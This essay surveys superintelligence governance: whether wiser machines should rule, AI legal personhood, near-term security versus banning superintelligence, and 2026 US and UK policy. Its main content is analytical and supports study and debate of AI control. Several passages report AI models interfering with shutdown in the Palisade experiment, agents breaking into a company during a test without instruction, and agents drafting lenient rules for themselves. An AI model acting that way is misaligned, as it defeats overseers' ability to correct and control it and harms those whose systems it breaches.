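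Few other fields have anything like Lean. Engineers can test a bridge design and doctors can run a trial, but trials are slow and may miss rare harms. In military strategy, diplomacy, economic policy and criminal justice, no procedure can confirm that a proposal is right before people act on it, and often they can't be sure afterwards either. If a government follows a machine's plan for avoiding a war and no war comes, the plan may have worked or there may never have been any danger.

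This also affects the off-switch game, because the human has to judge the machine's proposals. In mathematics, a formal check can keep the human error rate close to zero however clever the machine is, so even a very confident machine would have reason to wait for the human's decision. In strategy or diplomacy, the error rate might be 20% or worse, and at 20% the machine in the first example would already act alone. People would most want to verify a superintelligence's motives, but there is no formal check for those either.

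## If machines judged better than people, should they decide?

Suppose engineers solved every problem of control, and a superintelligence was harmless and wiser than people. Its choices in medicine, war or taxation would nearly always turn out better than people's. People would still have to settle who should make the decisions, because proving the machine safe wouldn't answer that question.

### Knowing best and being in charge

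The idea that those who know best should rule is old. Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, calls such a regime an "epistocracy". The usual argument for it, as *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets it out, is that political questions have true answers, that only a small elite knows them, and that those who know them should rule. Some democrats reply that no such elite exists because political knowledge is spread fairly evenly. That reply would fail if a machine knew better than everyone else.

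The argument for letting machines decide is that the outcomes would be better. Suppose a health ministry makes 100 decisions a year and each mistake leads to 50 deaths. If people get 70 decisions right and the machine would get 95 right, leaving the decisions to people results in 1,250 more deaths a year. Anyone who wants people to keep deciding has to explain what justifies those additional deaths.

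In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" It would be foolish to hold a vote on how to treat a patient, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

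Estlund doesn't think expertise can justify authority, because people can reasonably doubt who the experts are. One religion may be true, but its followers can't justify coercing everyone else by pointing out that they are right. He argues that a justification for power must be acceptable from every point of view except disqualified ones, such as those of crazy or vicious people. He still wants good decisions, since nobody would think a coin toss gave a law much authority, even though it would be perfectly fair. His model is the jury, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to get the answer right.

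### Replies on behalf of the machine

The economist Bryan Caplan answered Estlund in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006). He thinks "because I know best" is a much better reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us", and that the acceptability test comes close to assuming that democracy is right. Estlund had conceded in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that a majority bosses people too, and that some bosses are legitimate.

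The philosopher Jason Brennan tries to avoid the fallacy. According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he argues that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote, because incompetent people have no right to impose their decisions on others. This argument doesn't need the premise that experts have a right to rule. It seems to me the best argument for letting machines decide. If voters reject a vaccination programme that would have worked, some of the children who die will have had no vote. But the argument is incomplete, because taking power away from bad decision-makers doesn't by itself give it to anyone else.

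Estlund's own theory might help fill that gap. He holds that if it would be morally wrong to refuse consent to an authority, the authority can bind people as though they had consented. Suppose a machine had published forecasts of floods and drug side effects for thirty years and had been more accurate than every government agency. People might then have no reasonable grounds to doubt its expertise on those subjects, and refusing to let it decide might be as wrong as refusing to recognise a fair court.

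So Estlund's objection supports human rule most strongly on questions where there is no such record. No list of past successes could show whether a country should allow assisted dying, or how much people alive now should give up for people born in 200 years. Someone who disagreed with the machine about these questions would be neither crazy nor vicious. Many decisions mix ends and means, which makes it hard to have people choose the ends and machines the means. Approving a drug means predicting its effects and deciding how many deaths from side effects are acceptable in return for the cures.

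People could also appoint the machine, as parliaments appoint central bankers, and keep the power to dismiss it. That would largely answer Estlund's objection as long as they could really dismiss it, but they might not be able to after a generation of gradual disempowerment.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks a superintelligent machine would put human freedom at risk even if it were kind. He draws on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that holds that a slave with a gentle master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Sparrow concludes that concern for freedom gives people strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. Unlike most arguments for a halt, this one would still apply if the safety problem were completely solved. It is weaker against a machine that only gives advice, provided that people can ignore the advice and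 sometimes do.

Another philosopher, Wolfhart Totschnig, objects to treating superintelligence as a technical problem. He expects a political problem, in which intelligent agents that can harm each other have to coexist peacefully, and he warns that trying to control the machines might cause the catastrophe people want to prevent. A defender of deference can answer that a machine that already aims for what is best for people isn't a rival to make peace with. The vulnerability also probably wouldn't stay mutual. Both sides have something to bargain with while machines depend on people for electricity and chips, but a superintelligence might soon be able to supply itself. Totschnig's advice therefore seems most useful for the early years, when the terms of coexistence might still be negotiable.

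### Asking what people would want on reflection

A machine could also decide according to the values people themselves would hold after more thought. Bostrom's 2014 book calls this indirect normativity. Designers would give the machine a procedure for working out the right values instead of writing them down themselves, because they might get them wrong. For example, a superintelligence built to follow the moral code of ancient Athens would have preserved slavery, and people today presumably have moral blind spots too.

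The best-known version is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, from 2004. In his simplest example, a man wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, but he asks for the wrong box. A helper who knows where the diamond is should give him the other one. Yudkowsky wanted a machine to do this for humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes agreed.

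This partly answers Estlund's objection, because the machine would not be imposing a view of its own. The man with the diamond would thank his helper at once, but people in harder cases might not. A patient who refuses an operation on religious grounds might have agreed to it if she had known more and thought longer. The surgeon still may not operate, because the patient has not actually consented.

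The designers also have to decide whose wishes count. Yudkowsky proposed counting everyone alive, partly so that nobody would have a reason to fight over who programmed the machine. Animals and future generations would then count only as far as living people, on reflection, would care about them. If digital minds were included and each had an equal say, somebody could outvote eight billion people by making nine billion copies of one program.

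It is also unclear whether people's wishes would converge. Suppose the machine acts only on wishes that at least 80% of people would share on reflection. It would end malaria if 95% wanted that, but it would not abolish factory farming if only 70% did. With a threshold of 65%, it would do both. The designers' choice of threshold would then settle a moral question that the procedure was meant to leave to humanity. Yudkowsky suggested requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, which is cautious but favours whatever already exists. The order in which people consider things could matter too. Someone who studied animal suffering before the economics of farming might reach a different view from someone who learned the same facts in the reverse order.

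Checking the answer may be the hardest part. If the machine reported that people would, on reflection, want to stop having children, nobody could tell whether it had made a moral discovery or a mistake. Yudkowsky considered letting one person preview the outcome and veto it. But a judge from ancient Athens might well have vetoed the abolition of slavery, and a judge who approved every surprising result would not catch mistakes. Yudkowsky later advised against using the method for the first superintelligence, which he thought should have a much narrower task.

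Toby Ord and others have suggested that humanity should instead make itself safe and then take a long time to reflect. Machines could supply facts and arguments, and people would decide. This would be slower, and people would keep suffering from mistakes that a wiser machine could have prevented. But they could follow each step and change course, though a persuasive machine might still lead them to any conclusion.

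### What people might owe the machines

So far we have assumed that the machine has no interests of its own. If it did, controlling it to keep people safe might wrong it. Chin and colleagues contrast the usual assumption that control is good with the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that its value depends on what is being controlled. Self-control is usually good, perhaps for its own sake, while complete control over another person resembles slavery.

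Nyholm thinks some control of AI could count as self-control. When a hospital uses a diagnostic program to pursue its own goals, the program extends the hospital's agency, and controlling it is a kind of organisational self-discipline. But if a machine is a person, or even represents one, controlling it may be wrong even though leaving it uncontrolled may be unsafe. Nyholm doubts that robots will have humanlike minds. He worries more about what it would symbolise to have complete power over something that looks and acts like a human being, and he recommends avoiding humanoid robots unless there is a strong reason for the human form, such as therapy for autistic children.

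The philosopher Daniela Vacek replies that people neither have nor should want complete control over anything as complex as a person or an advanced AI system. They want considerable control, which is often acceptable even over other people. For example, employers direct their staff, and the head of a research project makes sure the team does the work. The role limits this control, so an employer may check an employee's work but not interfere with her religion.

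Vacek's examples show that control over another person isn't always wrong, but they fit a superintelligence badly. An employee can resign, and nobody designed her to want the job, whereas a machine might be unable to leave and might enjoy serving only because its makers trained it to. This probably doesn't matter to a machine that has no experiences, but if it has them, its makers may have seriously wronged it, even if it never complains. Nyholm's symbolic worry, by contrast, is fairly weak for a faceless system in a data centre, and it would be hard to regard a machine that understood far more than its users as merely an extension of them.

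### Legal persons and lawmakers

Courts and legislatures could face a version of this question, whether to make AI systems legal persons, before philosophers agree on an answer. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, distinguishes two reasons for making something a legal person: usefulness, as with companies, and moral worth, which is why the law came to recognise the rights of enslaved people and married women. He argues that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and, for now, none should.

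In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman thinks this could widen the accountability gap it was meant to close. If a self-driving car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which owns nothing. He would rather require the people behind the system to supervise it and set money aside for the harm it might do.

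He thinks the argument from moral worth fails for now because no AI system has shown evidence of consciousness. Courts have been reluctant to extend personhood even to animals. American judges rejected a claim on behalf of two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, reasoning that rights come with duties, even though babies have rights and no duties. Machines pose an extra problem because a system trained on human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any.

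Chesterman lists several options for states. They could reserve legal personality for human beings and their institutions, or make it a crime to build self-aware or self-replicating machines. They could let machines act on behalf of people in limited fields such as trading, but never in the machines' own name. Or they could agree on an international charter, so that no country changed AI's status on its own. He warns that with a superintelligence, people might have to ask whether the machines would recognise them, instead of the other way round.

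Machines can have a large role in the law without being persons. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, imagines a start-up whose AI agents collect data from websites, buy more under contract and sue when the seller fails to deliver. Such agents are in practice subject to the law, since they can break it, and they also use it for their own purposes. Fines may not deter them if, for example, they are a fleet of copies that owns nothing, and people may be unable to switch off an agent more capable than they are. Kolt would prefer agents that treat the law as a standard they ought to follow, as conscientious citizens do, but whether anyone can build them is an open question.

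AI systems have also started to help make the law. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and some American federal judges have used it to help prepare their opinions. At Anthropic's invitation, several Claude models helped write the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour. Kolt points out that an agent that helps write the rules that apply to it has a conflict of interest. It might draft lenient rules on cryptocurrency to make its own transactions easier.

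Even well-meant machine law could be bad for people living under it. Rules might change faster than anyone could learn them, or demand precautions no human could take. Enforcement could also become too effective. Kolt fears that AI agents able to detect every minor offence would make civil disobedience impossible. The students who sat at segregated lunch counters in the American South in 1960 could put pressure on the law partly because nobody could stop every protest before it began. A wise machine might never enforce an unjust law, but people would then rely on its judgement of which laws were unjust.

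Some scholars want to give AI agents rights to own property and make contracts, so that the agents would gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. Kolt thinks this could backfire, because companies have used similar rights to shape the law in their own favour. He expects people and machines to keep remaking the law together, and wants researchers to work on ensuring that people can still understand it and take part in shaping it.

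### What would be left for people to do

If Good's machine were the last invention people needed to make, people could keep inventing things, but nobody would depend on the results. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would give life meaning in a "solved world", where technology has met every practical need. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the paid work and people fill their time with other things, from deep redundancy, in which many of those other things become pointless too. People who exercise to stay fit would no longer need to if a pill worked better. A machine might be better than parents at teaching their children, and perhaps at comforting them.

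The philosopher John Danaher, in work with Nyholm, argued that automation could open an "achievement gap", because an achievement requires a person's own effort and skill to produce something valuable. A doctor who passes on a machine's correct diagnosis has helped the patient but hasn't achieved much. Mathematicians may be among the first to experience this, now that a model can produce hundreds of new results in one release.

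In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher looks for an answer in games and other activities people pursue for their own sake. A game sets up obstacles the players don't need to overcome, so a machine that could overcome them more easily doesn't spoil it. People still play chess decades after Deep Blue, and they admire those who play it well. The obvious objection is that someone who has spent her life trying to cure a disease wanted the patients to recover, and winning a game, however difficult, would be a poor substitute.

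Bostrom thinks much would remain, including pleasure, beauty, and purposes that people set for themselves or inherit from a community. Some of these purposes can't be handed over to machines, because it matters who carries them out. If a man promises his dying mother to tend her garden, a machine that grew better roses wouldn't keep the promise for him. Friendship may work the same way, at least for people who want to be loved by someone in particular.

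People may value governing themselves partly for the chance to take part, as they do playing chess. But a bad health policy, unlike a bad chess move, can kill other people, including some who may have cared very little about taking part in the decision. The value of taking part is therefore a better reason for people to keep making the decisions where mistakes would mainly harm themselves, such as how to run a town festival or what to do with their own lives, than to keep making health policy.

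## Why do many experts and governments put near-term security first?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, but criminals and hostile states can already use AI. The British and American governments have concentrated on near-term security, and many experts agree with that priority. Others, including a growing number of legislators, would put superintelligence first and ban it. The two sides disagree most about how much time is left to prepare, but also about how strong the evidence is and whom governments have a duty to protect.

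### What institutions have put first

Complaints about too much attention to the far future are older than today's AI. In a 2012 report by Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence regretted a tendency to "dwell on radical long-term outcomes of AI research" and overlook a broad range of other opportunities and challenges. Thorstad cites the panel at the start of his paper against the intelligence explosion. His own examples of issues with better evidence are bias, transparency and distortions of the labour market. None of these is a matter of near-term security, so people who agree that superintelligence shouldn't come first may still disagree about what should.

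In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which it had set up in 2023 to test advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the institute will focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and will not work on bias or freedom of speech. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called this a significant departure from the original mandate, which had ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity completely losing control of AI.

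However, the government had cut only one end of that range. Ten days after the announcement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute should look at tomorrow's risks as well as today's. Kyle (2025) warned that some of these might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them. He cited the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and his colleagues again discussed loss of control alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons, though they judged that the systems of early 2026 lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control.

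Concern about cyberattacks drove US policy. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. According to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026), the order followed months of reported debate inside the administration about how much advanced models would speed up cyberattacks.

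On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent external auditor, and have a board committee oversee the rest, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's guide, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The monitoring covers "the capabilities and alignment" of models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

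The companies also promise to make sure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, so the Accord does address a modest form of lost control, in which machines act against their makers' wishes. But none of its four layers concerns a machine that surpasses people, despite the title, which uses the government's new name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitments are also voluntary. The signatories say only that it may make sense to turn them into law as the technology develops.

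Putting near-term security first does not imply that experts in general dismiss the larger danger. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that the median AI researcher in surveys by the research group AI Impacts sees about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". Scher is an advocate, and the survey medians vary with the wording of the question. The figure is also consistent with putting either danger first, because a researcher who believes it may still think the next million pounds would do more good if spent on fighting fraud.

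### Evidence and feedback

Security officials can point to things that have already happened. Kyle reported that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had shown a clear upward trend over 18 months. He could say only that nobody yet knew the full extent of the risks from the models themselves. Journalists have reasoned similarly. One recalls, in DT Next's *Loss of control*, meeting Nate Soares in May 2026 and deciding not to write about his book. Mass unemployment and the politics of data centres seemed more pressing, and an article about extinction seemed premature at best and scaremongering at worst.

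This is a sensible way to treat most dangers, but it works badly for irreversible ones. A bank that loses money to fraud can repay its customers and fix the flaw, and other banks can learn from the case. Nobody could learn from human extinction, so waiting for a past example would mean never acting. The evidence has to be indirect, from experiments on weaker systems, near misses, and arguments about what stronger systems would do. It leaves more room for doubt, as the dispute over the Palisade shutdown experiment showed, but it can still change minds. The journalist in DT Next took up Soares's argument in the summer, after AI agents in a test had broken into a real company without being told to.

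Governments act on other threats without insisting on past examples. Britain and America prioritize biological weapons because one attack could kill a vast number of people, and officials started work on AI's role in them without waiting for an attack. If severity justifies that, it also justifies some work on loss of control. The cases still differ in degree, because doctors know from past epidemics what a pathogen can do, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence.

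Work on present threats also brings quicker feedback, so money spent on it produces results more reliably. Suppose a company sends its staff 1,000 fake phishing emails and 120 people click on the link. It installs a new filter, repeats the test a month later, and 30 people click. The company knows the filter helped and roughly how much. But until a superintelligence exists, nobody can test whether a method keeps it honest, and a method that works on a weaker model may not work on a superintelligence.

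This is probably the best practical reason for the ranking, though it has limits. Some research on loss of control does get prompt feedback. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda reworded the instructions in the shutdown experiment, they could see whether the models stopped interfering. Some security work gets hardly any feedback, since a decade without an engineered pandemic doesn't prove that the safeguards prevented one. Slow feedback is also a reason to start early, because the work will take longer. If a ministry funds only projects with results inside a year, it will get tools such as email filters, but not a way to check a machine's motives.

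### Victims, duties and votes

When Kyle announced the institute's new name, he said that the main job of any government was to keep its citizens safe. Present threats fit that job well. If a criminal uses a cloned voice to empty a pensioner's bank account, there is a victim, and the police have a duty to investigate. The renamed institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Loss of control to a superintelligence has harmed no one yet, and no agency is obviously responsible for preventing it. Perhaps no single government could prevent it, since a company abroad might build the machine.

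The lack of victims matters less if the danger is close. Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, thinks what people do in the next two to ten years will decide whether humanity survives. On that timeline, most of the potential victims are already alive, and governments already have duties to them. Governments also protect people they can't identify, for example by building flood defences.

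The worry about companies abroad is harder to answer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances and leave people free to use today's safe applications. The treaty would need the agreement of states that distrust one another, so a minister who can set up a fraud team next month understandably prefers to do that.

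Another advantage of near-term measures is that people can support them for different reasons. A legislator who considers superintelligence science fiction and one who expects it in three years can both vote to stop China from stealing American models. A ban on superintelligence appeals mainly to people who already think it might be built. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks both parties in Congress would back laws against model theft and stronger controls on chip exports.

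### Doubts that superintelligence will come

Some experts give superintelligence a low priority because they don't expect it. According to Common Dreams, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein has written that there is no risk it is coming and that the real danger is "technofascists". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. TVW quotes him as saying that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because people will get nearly all their information through AI. Thorstad's doubts about rapid growth are another reason not to expect superintelligence, though they don't rule out a slower route to it.

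How much this should affect priorities depends on how much confidence the doubters can justify. Someone who is 90% sure that superintelligence won't arrive this century still gives it a one in ten chance, and people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. To justify ignoring the problem, a sceptic would need to be nearly certain that superintelligence won't arrive, or to think that nothing done now could help. Past predictions about AI have often been wrong, in both directions, which is a reason not to be nearly certain.

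These sceptics also offer little support for what governments are doing. LeCun and Prescod-Weinstein fear concentrated power, and a government gains some of that power if it sees every advanced model before the public does. People who doubt superintelligence can just as well campaign for open models or limits on state surveillance as for a bigger cyber defence budget.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI methods may improve fast, but useful products come more slowly and organisations need decades to change how they work. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Factory owners got little from electricity until they had rebuilt their factories around it. Law and caution slow adoption further in risky fields such as medicine. The slow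 pace would give people time to adjust, and many would have jobs supervising AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, because a clever system can affect the world only through the access that people give it.

They mainly recommend resilience, the ability of a society to absorb shocks and recover from them. They would place many defences close to the point of attack. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a user selling shoes from one stealing passwords, but an email filter can check the sender and the link. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few approved companies because everyone would then depend on those companies not to fail.

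Their account seems strongest against the view that a very intelligent machine would be powerful as soon as it was switched on. It is weaker on timing. Hospitals and factories may take decades to adopt AI, but AI developers use their own newest models almost at once, as Anthropic does in its research. The agents that broke into a company in July did so during a test, before any cautious customer could reject them. Resilience would help with many dangers, including some from machines acting on their own, as long as people can still recover.

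### What waiting costs

Several of these arguments imply that officials should deal with present threats now and return to superintelligence when the evidence is better. Bengio and his colleagues call the choice of when to act an "evidence dilemma", because officials who act early may commit to measures that turn out to be useless, while those who wait may leave people unprotected.

Suppose it would take ten years to make superintelligence reasonably safe through some mix of research, law and treaties. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance superintelligence arrives within ten years and a 40% chance it arrives within fifteen.

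| Start of preparation | Preparation complete | Chance that superintelligence arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | In 10 years | 30% |
| After waiting five years for better evidence | In 15 years | 40% |

Waiting raises the chance of being late by ten percentage points, but even an early start fails three times in ten.

Those ten points have to be weighed against what the same effort would do for present security. Suppose that spending it on hospital networks and fraud prevention for five years would save 2,000 lives. Starting to prepare now makes the difference between being ready and being late in only one case in ten, so it is the better choice only if being ready would save more than 20,000 lives on average. That threshold is very low because, with eight billion lives at risk, being ready would only need more than a 1 in 400,000 chance of preventing extinction.

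People who accept this way of counting therefore nearly always favour an early start, and others distrust it for the same reason. Nobody can tell whether a programme has a 1 in 400,000 chance of success, has a 1 in 40 million chance, which would be too low to be worth it on these figures, or would make things worse. The calculation is persuasive only if somebody can describe preparations that have a decent chance of working.

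Better evidence might make preparations more effective. If superintelligence is certain to arrive eventually, preparations that start now would be in time in 70% of cases, and those that start five years later in 60%. Waiting would then be better if five years of evidence made the preparations more than about 17% more effective. But people who start now can also change course as they learn, so they can keep some of that benefit. A modest early effort that grows with the evidence looks better than either a full effort now or waiting.

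*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), published in TIME in October 2026, argues that people should not expect the reliable ten-year warning that would make waiting harmless. Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and says this reflects fundamental disputes about AI that probably won't be settled until it is too late to change course. He wants development to pause now and discussion to stop getting stuck on those disputes.

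Irving is right that waiting for certainty is a choice with its own risks. His 50% estimate is harder to defend, although he doesn't claim it is precise. Unresolved questions alone don't make the odds even. With three independent questions, each with an even chance of a bad answer, the probability of catastrophe is one in eight if all three answers must be bad, but seven in eight if one is enough. The proposed remedy, a pause, is also uncertain because it could fail or cause harm.

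Unlike an early start, a pause would move the arrival date. If the 30% in the example is spread evenly over the ten years, a five-year pause that began immediately would cut the chance of being late from 30% to 15%. That is a larger gain than avoiding a five-year delay in preparation, but it requires every serious developer to stop. Irving thinks this is less hopeless than it sounds. In an interview with Reed, he said an agreement among fewer than ten people, including company heads and the leaders of a couple of countries, might be enough.

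Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the American government's AI testing body from 2024 to 2026, makes a related argument in the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He says people should probably slow AI development now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow it sharply later. A company can't stop quickly in a crisis if nobody has agreed who gives the order or how to confirm that its rivals have stopped too. So two people who recently held senior scientific posts in government bodies concerned mainly with security now think the larger danger is urgent.

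An expert can fear that people will lose control to smarter machines and still recommend something close to near-term security. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, expects machines to outdo people in every field that people need to dominate to keep control of civilisation. According to LiFO's *Ερευνητής προειδοποιεί ότι ο κόσμος ίσως να μην προλάβει να προετοιμαστεί*, a Greek summary of his Guardian interview, he doubts that the science needed to guarantee reliable systems will be ready in time. He thinks the next best thing is to limit the damage, and his agency develops safeguards for the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as energy networks.

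### The case for banning superintelligence first

In October 2025 the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for such a ban. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he notes that the signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama. He adds that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to seek an international agreement. Miotti urges governments not to wait for another warning shot in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026).

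If superintelligence would probably end human control for good, preventing it comes first, because success against fraud and cyberattacks would be worth little once it arrived, whereas people who avoided it could keep working on every other problem. Miotti therefore rejects a slowdown alone, which would only postpone the danger. He also wants other AI development to continue, for defence and economic competitiveness, so a ban on superintelligence need not weaken near-term security.

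Defining what to ban is the main difficulty. Miotti describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. Hardly anyone would defend building that, but developers who disagree with him say they will be able to control their machines, so the law would have to ban particular abilities or methods instead. Such a rule might be so strict that it stops useful research, or so loose that it takes effect too late.

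Supporters of superintelligence also object that a ban would delay cures for diseases and cheap energy for people who need them. Others argue that if America stops, China will build superintelligence first. Supporters of a ban answer that extinction would affect China too, so both countries have a reason to agree, though they would still need a way to check on each other.

Support for the ban grew after 22 November, when Alexandr Wang of Meta published his warning. *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Wang thinks the hardest part of building systems smarter than people is probably already done. He finds it hard to imagine that people could keep control of AI that improved itself without constraint. His main example was the still unverified proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Wang knows more than most people about what Meta is building, but he is also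 in charge of building it. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it.

Some members of Congress drew the conclusion that Wang had avoided. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, said Congress's top priority must be to rein in the leading AI companies, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would also ban superintelligence, create a new cabinet-level agency, and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place. In December Sanders said AI development should be treated as a national emergency, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

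### Decisions since October 2026

The American government has mostly kept to voluntary measures. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders come from intelligence, trade regulation, defence research and federal personnel management. It has 120 days, until around February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. By mid-October the force had begun work and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

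On 3 December the Force and the companies set the first dates for carrying out the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also monitor alignment to make sure models don't get into digital systems in unexpected ways. The deadlines are short, but the duties are modest, and the companies will write the minimum standards themselves.

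In November California published proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories, and Representative Lori Trahan revised her FRONTIER Act to include catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two more bills followed, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model.

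The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, is the strictest of these proposals. It would place government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast models improve. Officials could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let them forbid fully automated research. These powers go well beyond near-term security, because using them would mean acting against an intelligence explosion before one had happened.

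Some of the companies now want binding rules as well. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. He also asked for a law requiring tests for loss of control alongside biological threats, cyber threats and risks to national security, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

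None of this is law yet. When the new Congress meets in January, the Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto by Trump, who opposes binding rules, would take eleven Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. Public opinion may help them, since 64% of Americans in a September poll reported by AP thought AI was developing too fast. But the Democrats have not agreed on which measures to pass, or on whether federal law should override state rules.

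Even a successful bill would take time to work. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt development almost at once, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in July 2027, they would take effect in January 2029. Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks an AI system will probably have built its own successor before then.

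## Does talk of superintelligence draw attention away from present harms?

Some critics object less to forecasts about superintelligence than to how much people talk about it. They think this talk draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions in policing, oppressive monitoring of workers, and misinformation. These harms overlap with near-term security concerns, but they also include harms caused by people who are neither criminals nor agents of a hostile state, such as employers who track warehouse staff with software.

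The complaint combines three claims:

- Public concern: people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- Money and law: funders and governments neglect present harms because they are busy with hypothetical machines.
- Corporate advantage: AI companies gain prestige, investment or lenient rules from the talk.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. For example, the public could stay worried about biased software while ministers, who listen to different people, write laws about something else.

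### Who makes the charge

Some experts voiced this worry before ChatGPT, in interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. They said that stories about superintelligence were important but might distract from the pressing issues of the day. The worry became prominent in 2023, after leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. That June, *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes the editorial's claim that the image of an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms" by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

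At a conference that month, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru similarly called the talk of extinction a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). Alex Hanna and Emily Bender complained in Scientific American that too much AI research comes from corporate laboratories or from academics with industry money.

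O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes all three claims in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in Noema in December 2025. He writes that handheld devices in Amazon's warehouses calculate workers' routes, monitor their bathroom breaks and automatically fire those who fall behind. Yet he says people discussing AI and work go straight to asking whether AGI will eliminate every job. He also describes the content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who suffer psychological trauma from looking at images of child abuse and violence all day so that AI systems can learn to filter such images.

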